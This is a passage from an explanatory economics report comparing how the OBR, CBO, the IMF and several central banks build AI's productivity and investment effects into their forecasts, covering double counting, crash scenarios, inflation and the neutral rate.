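The OBR also published an upside scenario in which productivity growth reaches 1.5%, and a downside one in which it stays at 0.5%. In November it attributed the upside to both a larger boost from AI and more of the recent weakness proving temporary. By March 2026 it cited a larger or faster boost from AI as one example of what could produce the 1.5%. For AI alone to supply the extra half point, its contribution would have to reach 0.7 pp within five years, which is close to the upper figure Bloomberg gives for ten years.

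### What the OBR changed in 2026

The OBR has published two forecasts since the review and kept its judgement on TFP, which includes the effect of AI, unchanged in both. The other components of potential growth have changed.

| Medium-term growth a year | March 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour supply | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 0.5% | about 0.3% |
| Capital deepening (contribution) | 0.2 pp | 0.2 pp | about 0.3 pp | about 0.3 pp |
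| TFP | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Labour productivity | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Potential output | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% | about 1.5% |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The October productivity figure is for 2031, a year later than in the two previous forecasts.

In March 2026 the OBR again listed AI adoption among the reasons for TFP growth to pick up, together with the planning reforms and the fading of past shocks. Its largest change to potential output came from migration statistics. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had found that many more British citizens were leaving the country than it had thought, so the OBR lowered its forecast of potential growth by an average of 0.1 pp a year, half as much as it expects AI to be adding to annual growth by the end of the decade. This comparison applies only to total output. Because the population is also smaller,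 forecast output per person was slightly higher than in November. A productivity gain from AI would raise both total output and output per person.

In October the OBR kept its figure for AI at 0.2 pp. It now expects productivity growth to dip to 0.7% in 2027, largely because of the jump in energy prices, and then recover. The upward revision since March comes mainly from capital deepening, because businesses had consistently invested more than the OBR expected. AI may have contributed to this too. If some of the additional investment went into data centres and computing equipment, its effect would appear under capital deepening, and the 0.2 pp would understate AI's contribution to the forecast.

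The share of British businesses using at least one type of AI rose from 15% to 30% in the two years to September 2026. The OBR did not raise its estimate. It had already expected adoption to grow, so the increase is not necessarily new information, and it considers the productivity figures for individual industries too volatile to draw much from yet.

The OBR adjusts its forecast for some uncertain influences but not others. In the same October forecast, it judged that the Employment Rights Act 2025 would probably reduce potential output, but that the effect was too uncertain for an explicit adjustment. It also describes the scale and timing of AI's effect as highly uncertain, yet it includes 0.2 pp for AI. The size of AI's effect may justify the difference. The OBR adjusts its forecast for tax and spending measures only if they change potential output by at least 0.1% by the fifth year,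 and AI's effect of about 0.6% would be well above that threshold. Still, including a probable gain while leaving out a probable loss makes the central forecast a little more favourable than it would be if the OBR treated both the same way.

### What the British Treasury uses

Many finance ministries write their own forecasts, but the British Treasury relies on the OBR's. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the Treasury's long-term fiscal modelling included assumptions about AI and productivity. Replying as a Treasury minister, Reynolds (2025) said in *Fiscal Policy* that the OBR was the official forecaster and included a long-run productivity assumption in its forecasts. In the baseline scenario of the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), productivity growth averages 1.4% a year over fifty years. That is higher than the 1.1% the OBR expects in 2031, but the average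 covers every source of productivity growth, so nobody can work out AI's share from it.

The British government also quotes estimates at least twice as large as the OBR's. The official paper *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, the second-largest gain in the G7 after the United States.

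Much of the difference comes from timing. The OECD's figures are averages over ten years, while the OBR's 0.2 pp is the rate AI reaches in the fifth year. If AI's contribution rises evenly to 0.2 pp in year five, as in the OBR's central forecast, and then evenly to 0.8 pp in year ten, the upper figure that Bloomberg reports, the annual additions sum to about 3.4% of output over the decade. Even on this path, the average is 0.34 pp a year, slightly less than the OECD's lowest estimate for Britain. The two bodies would therefore still disagree about how much AI will deliver within ten years if they reported it in the same way.

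The larger numbers don't directly affect the budget. The government can cite 1.2 pp to argue for investing in AI, but the OBR will judge the government's tax and spending plans against a forecast that includes 0.2 pp.

### When the trend already includes AI

Forecasters who add an estimate of AI's effect to a trend based on past data can count the same growth twice, because the trend already includes gains from earlier technologies, and AI's gains may partly replace those.

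The right amount to add is:

addition for AI = AI's contribution + contribution of other new technologies − contribution of new technologies in the past trend

Suppose that productivity grew by 1.5% a year over the past 25 years, with 0.4 percentage points (pp) of that coming from computers, software and the internet, and that AI will contribute 0.5 pp a year over the next decade. If the older technologies keep contributing 0.4 pp, the forecaster should add AI's full 0.5 pp and project growth of 2.0%. But if the older technologies stop contributing and AI takes their place, the forecaster should add only the 0.1 pp difference and project growth of 1.6%.

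A forecaster who adds the full 0.5 pp in the second case will overestimate growth by 0.4 pp a year and output by about 4% after ten years. One who adds only 0.1 pp in the first case will underestimate both by the same amounts.

Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much AI displaces other innovation. A company that buys an AI system to handle its invoices will probably not also buy conventional accounting software, and engineers who build AI models are not available for other projects. But medicine, energy and manufacturing also have sources of progress that do not depend on AI and can continue alongside it. The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases, so a forecaster can reasonably reduce the research estimates somewhat before adding them to a trend.

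Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07 pp a year is for AI's whole contribution to TFP, whereas CBO's similar figure of 0.1 pp may be an adjustment to its 25-year average of past growth. If so, CBO's figure is compatible with a total contribution of 0.1 pp or, as in the example, 0.5 pp, and need not be an endorsement of Acemoglu's estimate. Critics who call CBO pessimistic about AI may be comparing this adjustment with other people's estimates of the total.

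The OBR's old midpoint rule gave half its weight to the decade before the financial crisis, when computers and the internet were raising productivity quickly, so adding a separate allowance for AI would have risked counting a technology boom one and a half times. The new forecast carries less of this risk. Without AI's 0.2 percentage points, the November figure would be 0.8%. That is above the 0.6% average of the 2010s, but the OBR attributes the difference to the fading of past shocks and to the planning reforms, not to new technology.

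Forecasters also have to account for revisions to past data, which can change what a forecast implies even when its numbers stay the same. In September 2026, after the OBR had finalised its projections, the ONS published new estimates of hours worked that allow for more annual leave. These raised estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. Without AI, the OBR's forecast for productivity growth in 2031 would be 0.9%. That is more than double the old estimate of past growth, so on the old data the OBR appears to expect a strong recovery even before AI makes a difference. But it is slightly below the new estimate, so on the revised data AI keeps productivity growth from slowing in the forecast.

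The OBR has said it will consider the new data in its next forecast. It also points out that output per worker matters more for GDP and tax revenue than output per hour, and that the revision barely changes output per worker because the same workers produced the same output in fewer hours. Average growth in output per worker for 2010–2024 rose only from 0.6% to 0.7% a year. The OBR therefore has fairly good reason to change how it explains its forecast of total output, but little reason to raise that forecast.

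Double counting will become harder to avoid as AI's effects enter the data. If AI adds 0.5 pp a year to productivity growth for eight years, an unweighted 25-year average covering those years will be 0.16 pp higher. A forecaster who used that average as the trend and still made the same separate addition for AI would count part of its effect twice. Forecasters should therefore reduce the addition as more of AI's effect enters the trend.

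For the same reason, a forecaster that publishes an AI effect of zero, or no figure at all, may still expect something from AI. An institution that extends the trend of the past 25 years without mentioning AI would publish the same growth rate whether it believed that the technology is useless or that it will do about as much as the internet did. If the institution would have forecast lower growth had nobody invented AI, it is counting on AI even though it publishes no figure for it.

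In the table, only the rows for CBO and the OBR's central forecast show amounts that an official forecaster has added to a baseline specifically for AI.

| Institution | Date | Horizon | Measure | Figure | In the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | February 2026 | 2026 to 2036 | AI's addition to productivity growth | 0.1 pp a year | Yes |
| US administration | 2026 | Through 2036 | GDP growth from all causes | 3.0% a year | Yes, but the rate does not show AI's share |
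| OBR, central forecast | November 2025, repeated October 2026 | Five years | AI's addition to productivity growth | 0.2 pp a year by the end | Yes |
| OBR, upside scenario | November 2025 | Five years | Productivity growth, with more from AI and a stronger recovery from past shocks | 1.5% a year instead of 1.0% | No |
| OBR, upper figure (reported by Bloomberg) | November 2025 | Ten years | AI's addition to productivity growth | Up to 0.8 pp a year | No |
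| OBR, long-term baseline scenario | July 2026 | Fifty years | Productivity growth from all causes | 1.4% a year | Yes, but the rate does not show AI's share |
| British Treasury | July 2025 | Long term | Refers to the OBR | No figure of its own | Uses the OBR's |
| British government, citing the OECD | Undated | Ten years | AI's addition to labour productivity growth | 0.4 to 1.2 pp a year | No |

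## How the IMF treats the AI investment boom and its possible reversal

The IMF includes AI in its baseline mainly as spending, whereas CBO and the OBR include it as extra productivity. The IMF's July 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update* assumes "no exogenous boost to productivity growth", meaning that the forecasters did not add one by hand. AI raises the central forecast because companies are buying chips, servers and data centres, and the countries that make this equipment earn money from it. The baseline may still include some productivity gains, since the IMF also cites strong US productivity as a support for growth. But it treats both a large productivity gain from AI and a collapse in AI share prices as risks to the baseline.

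### Investment and trade in the baseline

The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) estimates that technology investment added about 0.3 percentage points to annualised US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That is three times what CBO expects AI to add to annual productivity growth. *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the opening chapter of the IMF's April outlook, reports that technology spending kept growing strongly in the last quarter of 2025, but imports offset its effect on US GDP.

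A world GDP forecast includes the imported equipment that a US forecast subtracts. When a US company buys $60 million of servers from Taiwan for a data centre, the purchase adds nothing to US GDP but up to $60 million to Taiwan's. The boom therefore adds more to the IMF's global figure than its effect on the United States alone would suggest.

Much of this growth has gone to a few Asian exporters. In the first quarter of 2026, annualised growth in the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) exceeded the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Growth in the rest of the world was 0.3 points below forecast. South Korea grew 7.5%, against a forecast of 1.8%, even though a war had cut energy supplies from the Middle East, on which it depends heavily.

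Buyers of chips and other AI equipment are even more concentrated than sellers. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). If companies in those two countries changed their plans, most of the exporters' extra sales would be at risk.

The IMF assumes that the AI investment boom will moderate rather than reverse. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so growth can slow even if no company cancels a data centre. If companies raise their AI spending by $200 billion one year and by $100 billion the next, the boost to growth halves even though spending is at a record high.

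### The January 2026 scenarios

In January 2026 the IMF forecast world growth of 3.3% for that year and gave figures for AI doing better or worse than expected.

| | Effect on world growth in 2026 | World growth in 2026 | Effect in the medium term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 3.3% | None |
| Faster AI adoption | Up to +0.3 pp | Up to 3.6% | +0.1 to 0.8 pp a year |
| AI share correction with tighter financial conditions | −0.4 pp | 2.9% | No figure |

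In the upside case, spending on data centres, power and software raises demand immediately and lets other firms adopt AI sooner. If those firms become more productive, AI companies earn enough to justify their share prices. Households that own the shares then keep their wealth and continue spending, and lenders have little reason to withdraw credit. Over several years, more productive firms take business from less productive ones, which raises productivity further.

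According to the IMF, the size of the medium-term gain depends on how fast firms adopt AI and how far countries improve their readiness for it. Sharing the benefits widely would also require enough electricity and critical inputs, and programmes to help workers change jobs. The IMF's upper figure of 0.8 percentage points matches the OBR's upper figure for Britain after ten years, but it covers the whole world, including countries where few firms use AI.

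In the IMF's downside scenario, investors decide they expected too much from AI. Technology companies cut investment sharply, other firms spend less on adopting AI, and share prices fall. Some data centres and chips stand idle and soon become obsolete, while workers and capital have to move to other industries at some cost. Households feel poorer and spend less. Exporters of chips and equipment lose orders, and tighter credit spreads the damage to countries that have little to do with AI.

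A fall in share prices would matter more now than after the dot-com boom because the stock market is much larger relative to output. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026), a blog post published with the January forecast, puts the value of US shares at 226% of output, up from 132% in 2001. A 10% fall would now wipe out wealth equal to 22.6% of a year's output, compared with 13.2% in 2001. If shareholders cut their spending by two cents for every dollar they lost, today's 10% fall would reduce consumption by about 0.45% of output.

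The same post estimates that US shares are about half as overvalued as they were in the dot-com boom. But relative to output, the market is 1.7 times as large as it was then, so a percentage fall half as large would still destroy about 86% as much wealth.

Credit could make the losses worse. The IMF notes that AI companies increasingly borrow to pay for their investment, and that the cost of insuring some firms' debt against default has risen. Large AI companies also invest in one another while securing future orders. If a chip maker buys a stake in an AI developer that uses the money to buy its chips, and the developer then fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment. These arrangements also make it harder for lenders to see how much demand comes from customers outside the group.

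IMF staff took the 0.4 pp from a scenario they had published in October 2025, in which a moderate correction in AI shares was one part of a general tightening of financial conditions. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of an AI crash, because some of the loss would occur even if AI shares held up. A severe correction, however, would do more damage than the moderate one in the scenario. The IMF calls the effect highly uncertain and says it depends on how financial conditions react.

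### A sudden loss and a slow gain

Most of the upside for 2026 (up to +0.3 pp) is a gradual increase in what the economy can produce, while the downside (−0.4 pp) is a financial shock that does most of its damage within a year or two. The two figures are therefore not the ends of an error band.

If growth drops by 0.4 percentage points for one year and then returns to its baseline rate, output stays about 0.4% below the baseline. Five years of the medium-term gain would raise output to between 0.5% and 4.1% above the baseline. The largest productivity gain would therefore affect output about ten times as much as the modelled market shock, but it would come too late to offset a fall in tax revenue next year.

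The two scenarios could also happen one after the other. A crash in 2027 would not stop firms from using the AI models that already exist, and productivity could rise throughout the following decade. At 0.8 percentage points a year, the extra growth would make up a 0.4% loss in six months, while at 0.1 percentage points it would take four years. A forecaster who averages the two scenarios would get a path close to the baseline and miss both the recession and the recovery.

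The IMF did not assign probabilities to the January scenarios. It judged that risks to the overall outlook were tilted to the downside, but that judgement also covers trade disputes, wars and government debt, so it does not mean that the IMF considers an AI crash more likely than an AI productivity boom.

### When profits disappoint but productivity rises

In January the IMF named two possible triggers for a correction. AI's productivity gains could fall short of expectations, or AI companies could fail to earn enough to justify their share prices. The second can happen without the first, because AI companies can lose money on a technology that makes their customers much more productive.

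Suppose an AI model saves a law firm $100 of work on each contract, and running the model costs $5. If the AI company has no competitors, it might charge $60 and earn a $55 profit. If several companies offer equally good models, the price might fall to $6 and the profit to $1. The economy saves $95 of resources in both cases, but in the second case the law firm and its clients keep $94 of that. Investors who valued the AI company on a $55 profit would sell its shares, even though the productivity forecast was right.

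Model prices have already been falling. After the 80% drop that the OECD economists cite, a company selling a model of the same quality needs five times as many sales to earn the same revenue. Cheaper models speed up adoption, which supports the IMF's upside scenario, but they also make it harder for AI companies to repay what they borrowed for data centres.

A fall in AI share prices is weak evidence for lowering a ten-year productivity estimate, but much better evidence about next year's investment and consumption. High share prices are an equally poor guide to productivity, since investors may expect a few companies to keep most of the gains.

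A crash could still reduce later productivity gains by leaving firms with less computing power or less money to adopt AI. After the dot-com crash, the fibre-optic cables that bankrupt telecoms companies had laid kept carrying internet traffic for many years. AI chips lose value much faster, so a data centre that stood idle for three years would be worth far less to its next owner.

### What changed between April and October 2026

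The IMF revised its world forecast three times after January, but war in the Middle East caused most of the changes in the global figures.

| Forecast published in | World growth, 2026 | World growth, 2027 | How the IMF described AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.2% | Investment supports growth, but its momentum slows |
| April 2026 | 3.1% | 3.2% | Technology investment is one of several supports |
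| July 2026 | 3.0% | 3.4% | Faster AI-driven demand partly offsets the war |
| October 2026 | 3.1% | 3.4% | AI investment largely explains the small upgrade |

Without the war that began at the end of February, the IMF would have raised its April forecast for 2026 to 3.4%. The April *World Economic Outlook* replaced the normal baseline with a "reference forecast" that assumed a short war. Its two downside scenarios assumed a longer war and higher energy prices. In the milder one, world growth fell to 2.5%, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026). The official summary, which the blog Diplomatizzando reposted as *IMF has published the latest World Economic Outlook* (2026), still lists a reassessment of AI-driven productivity among the risks to growth.

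By July, strong exports of AI hardware had joined the war as one of the two main forces in the forecast. The IMF called the risks from AI "distinctly two-sided". Investment might lead to wider use and efficiency gains sooner than expected, or investors might lower their expectations and set off a correction. The IMF described both possibilities in some detail but gave no new growth figures for either. A good part of the rise in the 2027 forecast from 3.2% to 3.4% came from a stronger expected rebound in the Middle East after the war, rather than from AI.

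The IMF's October forecast for world growth in 2026 was 0.1 pp higher than July's. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes the increase largely to continued investment in AI infrastructure. The gains were narrow. *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the IMF lowered its forecasts for about 47% of economies, and that 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. It also reports that the IMF put the net cost of closing the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil tankers, at about 0.3 pp of world growth in 2026. January's upside from AI would have just offset this cost.

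In October, as in January and July, the IMF assumed that the AI boom would moderate. Yet its 2026 growth forecast for South Korea rose from 1.9% in January to 2.6% in July and 3.3% in October. The assumption has so far been too cautious about the countries that make AI equipment. It could still be right for 2027, because companies would have to keep raising their spending from an ever higher level for the boom to add as much to growth as before.

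The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives AI more attention in its warnings about risks than in its estimates of their effects. The only table in the risk box shows the outlook under a "Commodity and Bond Market Scenario". The IMF also analysed a broad fall in asset prices, but Hou (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* ("IMF: global growth slows to 3.1%, inflation risk rekindled"), reports that this fall was caused by a general shift in market sentiment, not by AI or the war. An AI crash would probably have different effects even if share prices fell by the same amount, because orders for chips and data centres would also fall.

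In Hou's account of the AI risk, as in January's, weaker expectations lead to lower investment, falling share prices and tighter credit. The IMF's separate *Global Financial Stability Report* places more weight on debt. Jinrongjie's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026) ("IMF reports warn of global economic and financial risks") says the IMF now counts high AI valuations and rising borrowing in the industry among the main threats to markets, and warns that a correction could spread worldwide through the financing links between firms. January's −0.4 pp figure is a year older than these warnings, so it may understate the damage a correction would do now.

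According to Hou, the IMF still regards AI as a boost to demand and considers it an open question whether AI will also raise supply through productivity. The central forecast was still for an investment boom.

### Which countries gain

A country can gain from AI by selling the equipment or by using the technology, and different countries are well placed for each. South Korea's exports rise when an American company builds a data centre, whether or not Korean offices use AI. Countries that sell equipment benefit first, and a fall in investment would also hurt them first.

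IMF economists have separately modelled the gains from using AI. *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the world economy in which industries and countries trade with one another. Countries differ in exposure (how much of the economy consists of industries whose work AI can affect), preparedness (how well the country can put AI to use) and access (whether its firms can obtain the necessary data and technology). Cerutti and colleagues found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access narrowed the gap but did not close it, because poorer countries have fewer of the industries in which AI saves the most work.

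Other work supports the direction of this result. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) warns that economies without the necessary physical, digital and institutional foundations could fall behind, and notes that models trained mainly on English-language data may need a lot of adaptation elsewhere. The IMF likewise says low-income countries would need better electricity supply, digital infrastructure and skills to benefit from AI. Many of them import energy and sell little AI hardware, so in 2026 they are paying more for oil without earning much from the boom.

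These differences help explain why the January range for the medium term is so wide. If AI spreads quickly only in rich countries, it will raise the world average by less. A gain of 0.8 percentage points a year for the whole world would require rapid adoption in large emerging economies too. Forecasters know little about how widely those economies use AI now. The OECD, for example, has had trouble measuring how many Indian firms use it.

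## How central banks judge AI's effect on supply, demand and interest rates

A central bank has to judge whether AI is raising spending faster than it raises what the economy can produce. If spending rises first, AI adds to inflation and gives the bank a reason to raise interest rates, whereas an earlier rise in productive capacity holds inflation down and gives it a reason to cut them. Because central banks look two or three years ahead, this order matters more to them than the eventual size of the economy. Budget offices can mostly leave the question open, since tax revenue in 2035 depends on how large the economy is by then.

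Higher productivity always raises both supply and demand, because people who produce more also earn and spend more. Its effect on inflation therefore depends on how much and how soon each rises relative to the other, and on how the central bank responds, as the Bank of England working paper *Productivity and inflation dynamics* (2026) explains.

### Spending first, capacity later

Data-centre investment and spending by shareholders raise demand before wider use of AI raises potential output, so AI's effect on the output gap can change direction. In the invented example below, AI lifts demand by 0.6% straight away and potential output by 0.2% each year.

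| Year | AI's effect on demand | AI's effect on potential output | AI's effect on the output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6% | +0.2% | +0.4 pp |
| 2 | +0.6% | +0.4% | +0.2 pp |
| 3 | +0.6% | +0.6% | 0 |
| 4 | +0.6% | +0.8% | −0.2 pp |
| 5 | +0.6% | +1.0% | −0.4 pp |

The central bank has a reason to raise rates in the first two years and to lower them in the last two, although the technology improves at the same pace throughout. The example keeps demand fixed for simplicity. In practice, spending would rise with incomes, so the later gaps would be smaller.

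If households and firms knew at once how much AI would earn them, they would also spend part of the gain before receiving it, pushing up inflation early. In the speech *AI and monetary policy*, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's (ECB) Executive Board, calls that degree of foresight hardly realistic. People change their spending habits slowly, and few know whether AI will raise their pay or eliminate their job. Lane thinks it more plausible that they will learn about the gains as they arrive, which would greatly weaken the early effect on inflation. The effect on demand also depends on who receives the income. If AI mainly makes capital more productive, most of the gain goes to the owners of capital, who tend to save more of their income than workers do.

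AI investment has not yet raised total US investment by much. Five companies may spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027, close to a fifth of the roughly $5.5 trillion a year of US private investment. Yet the Minneapolis Fed finds that private investment is roughly the same share of GDP as in 2018, because housebuilding and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk as shares of GDP. High interest rates discourage building, and data centres compete with it for materials and possibly for funds. If rates fell, housebuilding could recover while AI investment was still growing, and total demand would rise much faster.

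AI also affects inflation through firms' costs. Lane cites a simulation by IMF economists in which AI raises US electricity prices by 8.6% by 2030. If households spend 3% of their budgets on electricity, this adds a total of about 0.3% to consumer prices over several years, not counting the higher electricity costs that firms pass on to customers. Federal Reserve staff have already found that chip and software prices have risen enough to affect headline US inflation.

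AI could also lower inflation by slowing the growth of labour costs. If wages rise by 3.5% a year and productivity by 1.0%, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by about 2.5%. An extra 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth lowers that to about 2.3%, provided that wages do not rise faster in response. The productivity gain most official forecasters expect from AI would therefore lower inflation by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, about as much as more expensive chips and electricity could add.

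### The Bank of Canada's baseline

Of the four central banks compared here, the Bank of Canada most clearly includes AI's productivity effect in its baseline. *Potential output in Canada*, the bank's annual staff assessment (Chernoff, Houle and colleagues, 2026), adds 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth for AI from 2026 to 2029. A year earlier, bank staff had treated AI only as an upside risk to growth. They moved it into the baseline because surveys showed more firms and workers using it.

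In a May 2026 speech, *AI is knocking*, Bank of Canada external deputy governor Michelle Alexopoulos said that the bank's projections and estimates of potential output already included limited gains from AI. She reported that about 12% of Canadian businesses used AI in 2025, up from 3% in 2022. The share ranged from 1.5% in hotels and restaurants to more than 30% in finance and insurance.

Chernoff and colleagues use Acemoglu's task formula with Canadian figures for exposure and for labour's share of cost:

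29% task exposure × 45% profitable × 27% labour saving × 57% labour's share = 2.0% over ten years

The Canadian staff projection assumes that AI adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth from the start. In the OBR's projection, the effect reaches 0.2 points only in the fifth year. If the OBR's effect builds up in equal steps, AI adds about 0.6% to British output after five years, compared with about 1.0% to Canadian output. The extra investment that the Canadian staff expect AI to attract would raise their total further.

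In the upside case, 60% of exposed tasks are profitable and the labour saving is 40%, which doubles AI's contribution to 0.4 percentage points a year. In the downside case, the staff allow for a rise of 0.3 points in the trend unemployment rate, because about 29% of occupations are exposed and workers in them face an unemployment risk 1.2 points higher than others. This higher unemployment would lower potential growth by about 0.1 points a year. Neither case covers the possibility that AI adds nothing to productivity. That would lower growth by 0.2 points a year, twice as much as the published downside.

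Chernoff and colleagues call their estimate somewhat conservative. They assume that Canada will gain much less from AI than the United States, as it did from computers and the internet in the early 2000s. They also leave out any future improvement in AI, which is very cautious for a ten-year estimate given how much the models have improved since the experiments behind the 27% saving.

Even with AI, the overall Canadian forecast is not strong. US tariffs lower potential growth by an average of 0.2 points a year between 2026 and 2028, which cancels AI's direct contribution. Potential growth rises from 1.2% in 2026 to 1.8% in 2029. AI's direct contribution is the same every year, so it cannot by itself explain that rise, and the staff also expect investment to recover. In September the Bank of Canada's *The AI transformation* (2026) still described AI's effect on output and jobs as uncertain.

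### What British firms report

The Bank of England regularly surveys British businesses through the Decision Maker Panel. In results from the bank's November 2026 report, quoted in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), firms estimated that AI had raised productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years. The bank puts this at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024 and describes the rise as modest.

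If the firms are right, AI is already adding nearly as much to productivity each year as the OBR expects it to add in 2031. But managers cannot observe how productive their firms would have been without AI, so their answers are informed guesses. In a post on the bank's staff blog, *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, Batten (2026) uses industry data instead and finds some indication that AI is contributing to productivity growth.

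British output per worker has picked up since early 2024, but the bank attributes most of the improvement to weaker hiring. Many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2022 and 2023, when recruiting was hard, and have since stopped doing so. Higher minimum wages and employer taxes have also reduced the number of lower-paid jobs. Firms become more productive when they serve the same customers with fewer idle staff, but this is a one-time gain.

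Firms expect much more from AI over the next three years, about 0.9 percentage points a year. This is more than four times the OBR's figure, but it is the firms' expectation, not the bank's forecast. *The Central Bank Measured Me And Found Me Underwhelming* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post about the November report, adds that firms expect roughly half of the gain to come from faster output growth and half from slower employment growth. On that split, AI would raise the firms' output growth by only about 0.45 points a year. The economy as a whole would gain more if the people they did not hire found work elsewhere.

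AI has had a larger effect on British demand. Heaton reports that the bank estimates new AI activity accounts for just under a fifth of UK growth since the start of 2026. Most of that contribution comes from companies that develop and install AI, and little comes from higher output among their customers. On 9 November, governor Andrew Bailey said that AI investment helped explain why the economy had held up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). He also warned that investors may be counting on gains that arrive late or never.

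That resilience has already affected interest rates. In July the Bank of England's rate-setting committee expected a weak economy to stop higher energy prices from feeding into wages and other prices. By November it was less confident, and it voted 8–1 to raise its rate to 4%. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives energy prices as the main reason, but says that stronger activity strengthened the case for the increase. AI has therefore probably raised British interest rates slightly so far.

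The bank's baseline reflects AI spending through recent growth data. The survey figure of 0.5% describes the past, and the bank has not presented it as an addition to future potential output. Bailey said in May that AI "may well ride to the rescue", but called the timing an open question (Bruce, 2026, *BoE's Bailey says AI productivity boost may take time to emerge*).

### The ECB's range

ECB staff estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro area productivity growth over the next ten years if firms adopt it broadly, and about half as much if they adopt it more slowly. Boris Vujčić, an ECB policymaker, gave these figures in a speech published on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026). Over the decade, AI could raise productivity by a total of 3% to 4% with broad adoption, or 1.5% to 2% with slower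 adoption.

Vujčić also said that the share of euro area workers who use AI at work has doubled since 2024, to more than half, and that the typical user reports saving about three hours a week. That is about 8% of a 36-hour week. If half of all workers saved that much time and spent all of it producing more, output would already be about 4% higher, which is the most that ECB staff expect after ten years of broad adoption. Euro area productivity has shown no such jump. Either workers overstate the time they save or much of that time does not yet lead to more output, so surveys of hours saved are a poor substitute for estimates of productivity.

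The order of effects may be different in Europe, because most of the investment is elsewhere. Vujčić said the United States has about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity and Europe less than 5%. If that continues, Lane expects European investment and energy demand to rise relatively little, but Europe would still pay more for the goods and commodities that AI companies buy worldwide. If European firms adopt AI quickly and need their own equipment to do so, AI will also raise demand within the euro area.

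The 0.3 to 0.4 points are an estimate of what AI could do, and the ECB has not presented them as part of its baseline. Lane gives no figure for the baseline. He concludes that the ECB should judge AI's overall effect from the data as they arrive.

### What the Federal Reserve publishes

The Federal Reserve has published plenty of analysis of AI but hasn't said how much AI contributes to its baseline forecast. Fed staff called the uncertainty around their forecast elevated, partly because of the "potential economic effects of AI investment and adoption", according to minutes of the June 2026 meeting quoted by the Minneapolis Fed. The Fed releases the full staff forecasts only after about five years, so any number for AI in the June forecast will stay confidential until the 2030s.

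Fed policymakers also publish their own projections for growth and the interest rate in the longer run. Subtracting the 2% inflation target from the projected interest rate gives their estimate of the neutral real rate, r*, so a projection of 3% implies an r* of 1%. These projections can show whether a policymaker has become more optimistic about growth, but not why. Immigration, ageing and government debt affect them too, and policymakers do not publish a breakdown by cause. A rise in projected growth with no change in the projected interest rate would suggest that they do not expect faster growth to raise r*.

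| Central bank | Figure for AI | What the figure describes | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | 0.2 pp a year, with 0.4 pp in the upside case | TFP growth, 2026 to 2029 | Baseline and risk scenarios |
| Bank of England | 0.1 to 0.2 pp a year | Productivity growth since early 2024, as firms estimate it | Recent spending in the baseline; productivity in supporting analysis |
| ECB | 0.3 to 0.4 pp a year, or about half with slower adoption | Productivity growth over ten years | Speeches and staff research |
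| Federal Reserve | No published figure | | Staff judgement about uncertainty, speeches and research |

### Why AI could raise the neutral rate

The neutral rate balances what people want to save against what firms want to invest. AI can raise it from both sides. Firms want to borrow more to build data centres and adopt AI, while households that expect higher incomes see less need to save. A standard model expresses the household side in a formula:

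r* = impatience + σ × expected growth in consumption per person

Impatience is the return people need to postpone spending when their incomes are flat. The parameter σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending over time, and economists often set it at 1 or 2. If σ is 1 and consumption grows in line with productivity, extra productivity growth of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, the ECB staff estimate, would raise r* by the same amount. That is between one and two quarter-point interest-rate moves. If σ is 2, r* would rise by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

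How long the rise in the neutral interest rate (r*) lasts depends on whether AI raises only the level of productivity or also its long-run growth rate. Lane explains that if firms adopt AI along an S-shaped curve and productivity then levels off, r* will rise during the transition and fall back afterwards. If AI permanently speeds up innovation, r* will stay higher. A central bank might therefore face a higher neutral rate for ten years without being able to tell whether the change is permanent.

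Several things could keep r* from rising. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more. If investors move capital from Europe to AI projects in the United States and China, European investment may fall and lower r* there, even while European firms benefit from AI licensed from abroad. Lane also describes a scenario in which heavy investment first raises interest rates, but they later fall sharply as capital becomes abundant and most income goes to owners who save much of it. He considers the net effect on r* uncertain.

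Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, expects AI to raise neutral interest rates in the short and medium run, but perhaps not by much. The formula ties the neutral rate, r*, to growth in consumption. Technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, so an investment boom in that sector may raise r* less than its effect on GDP would suggest.

### The dispute over lower rates

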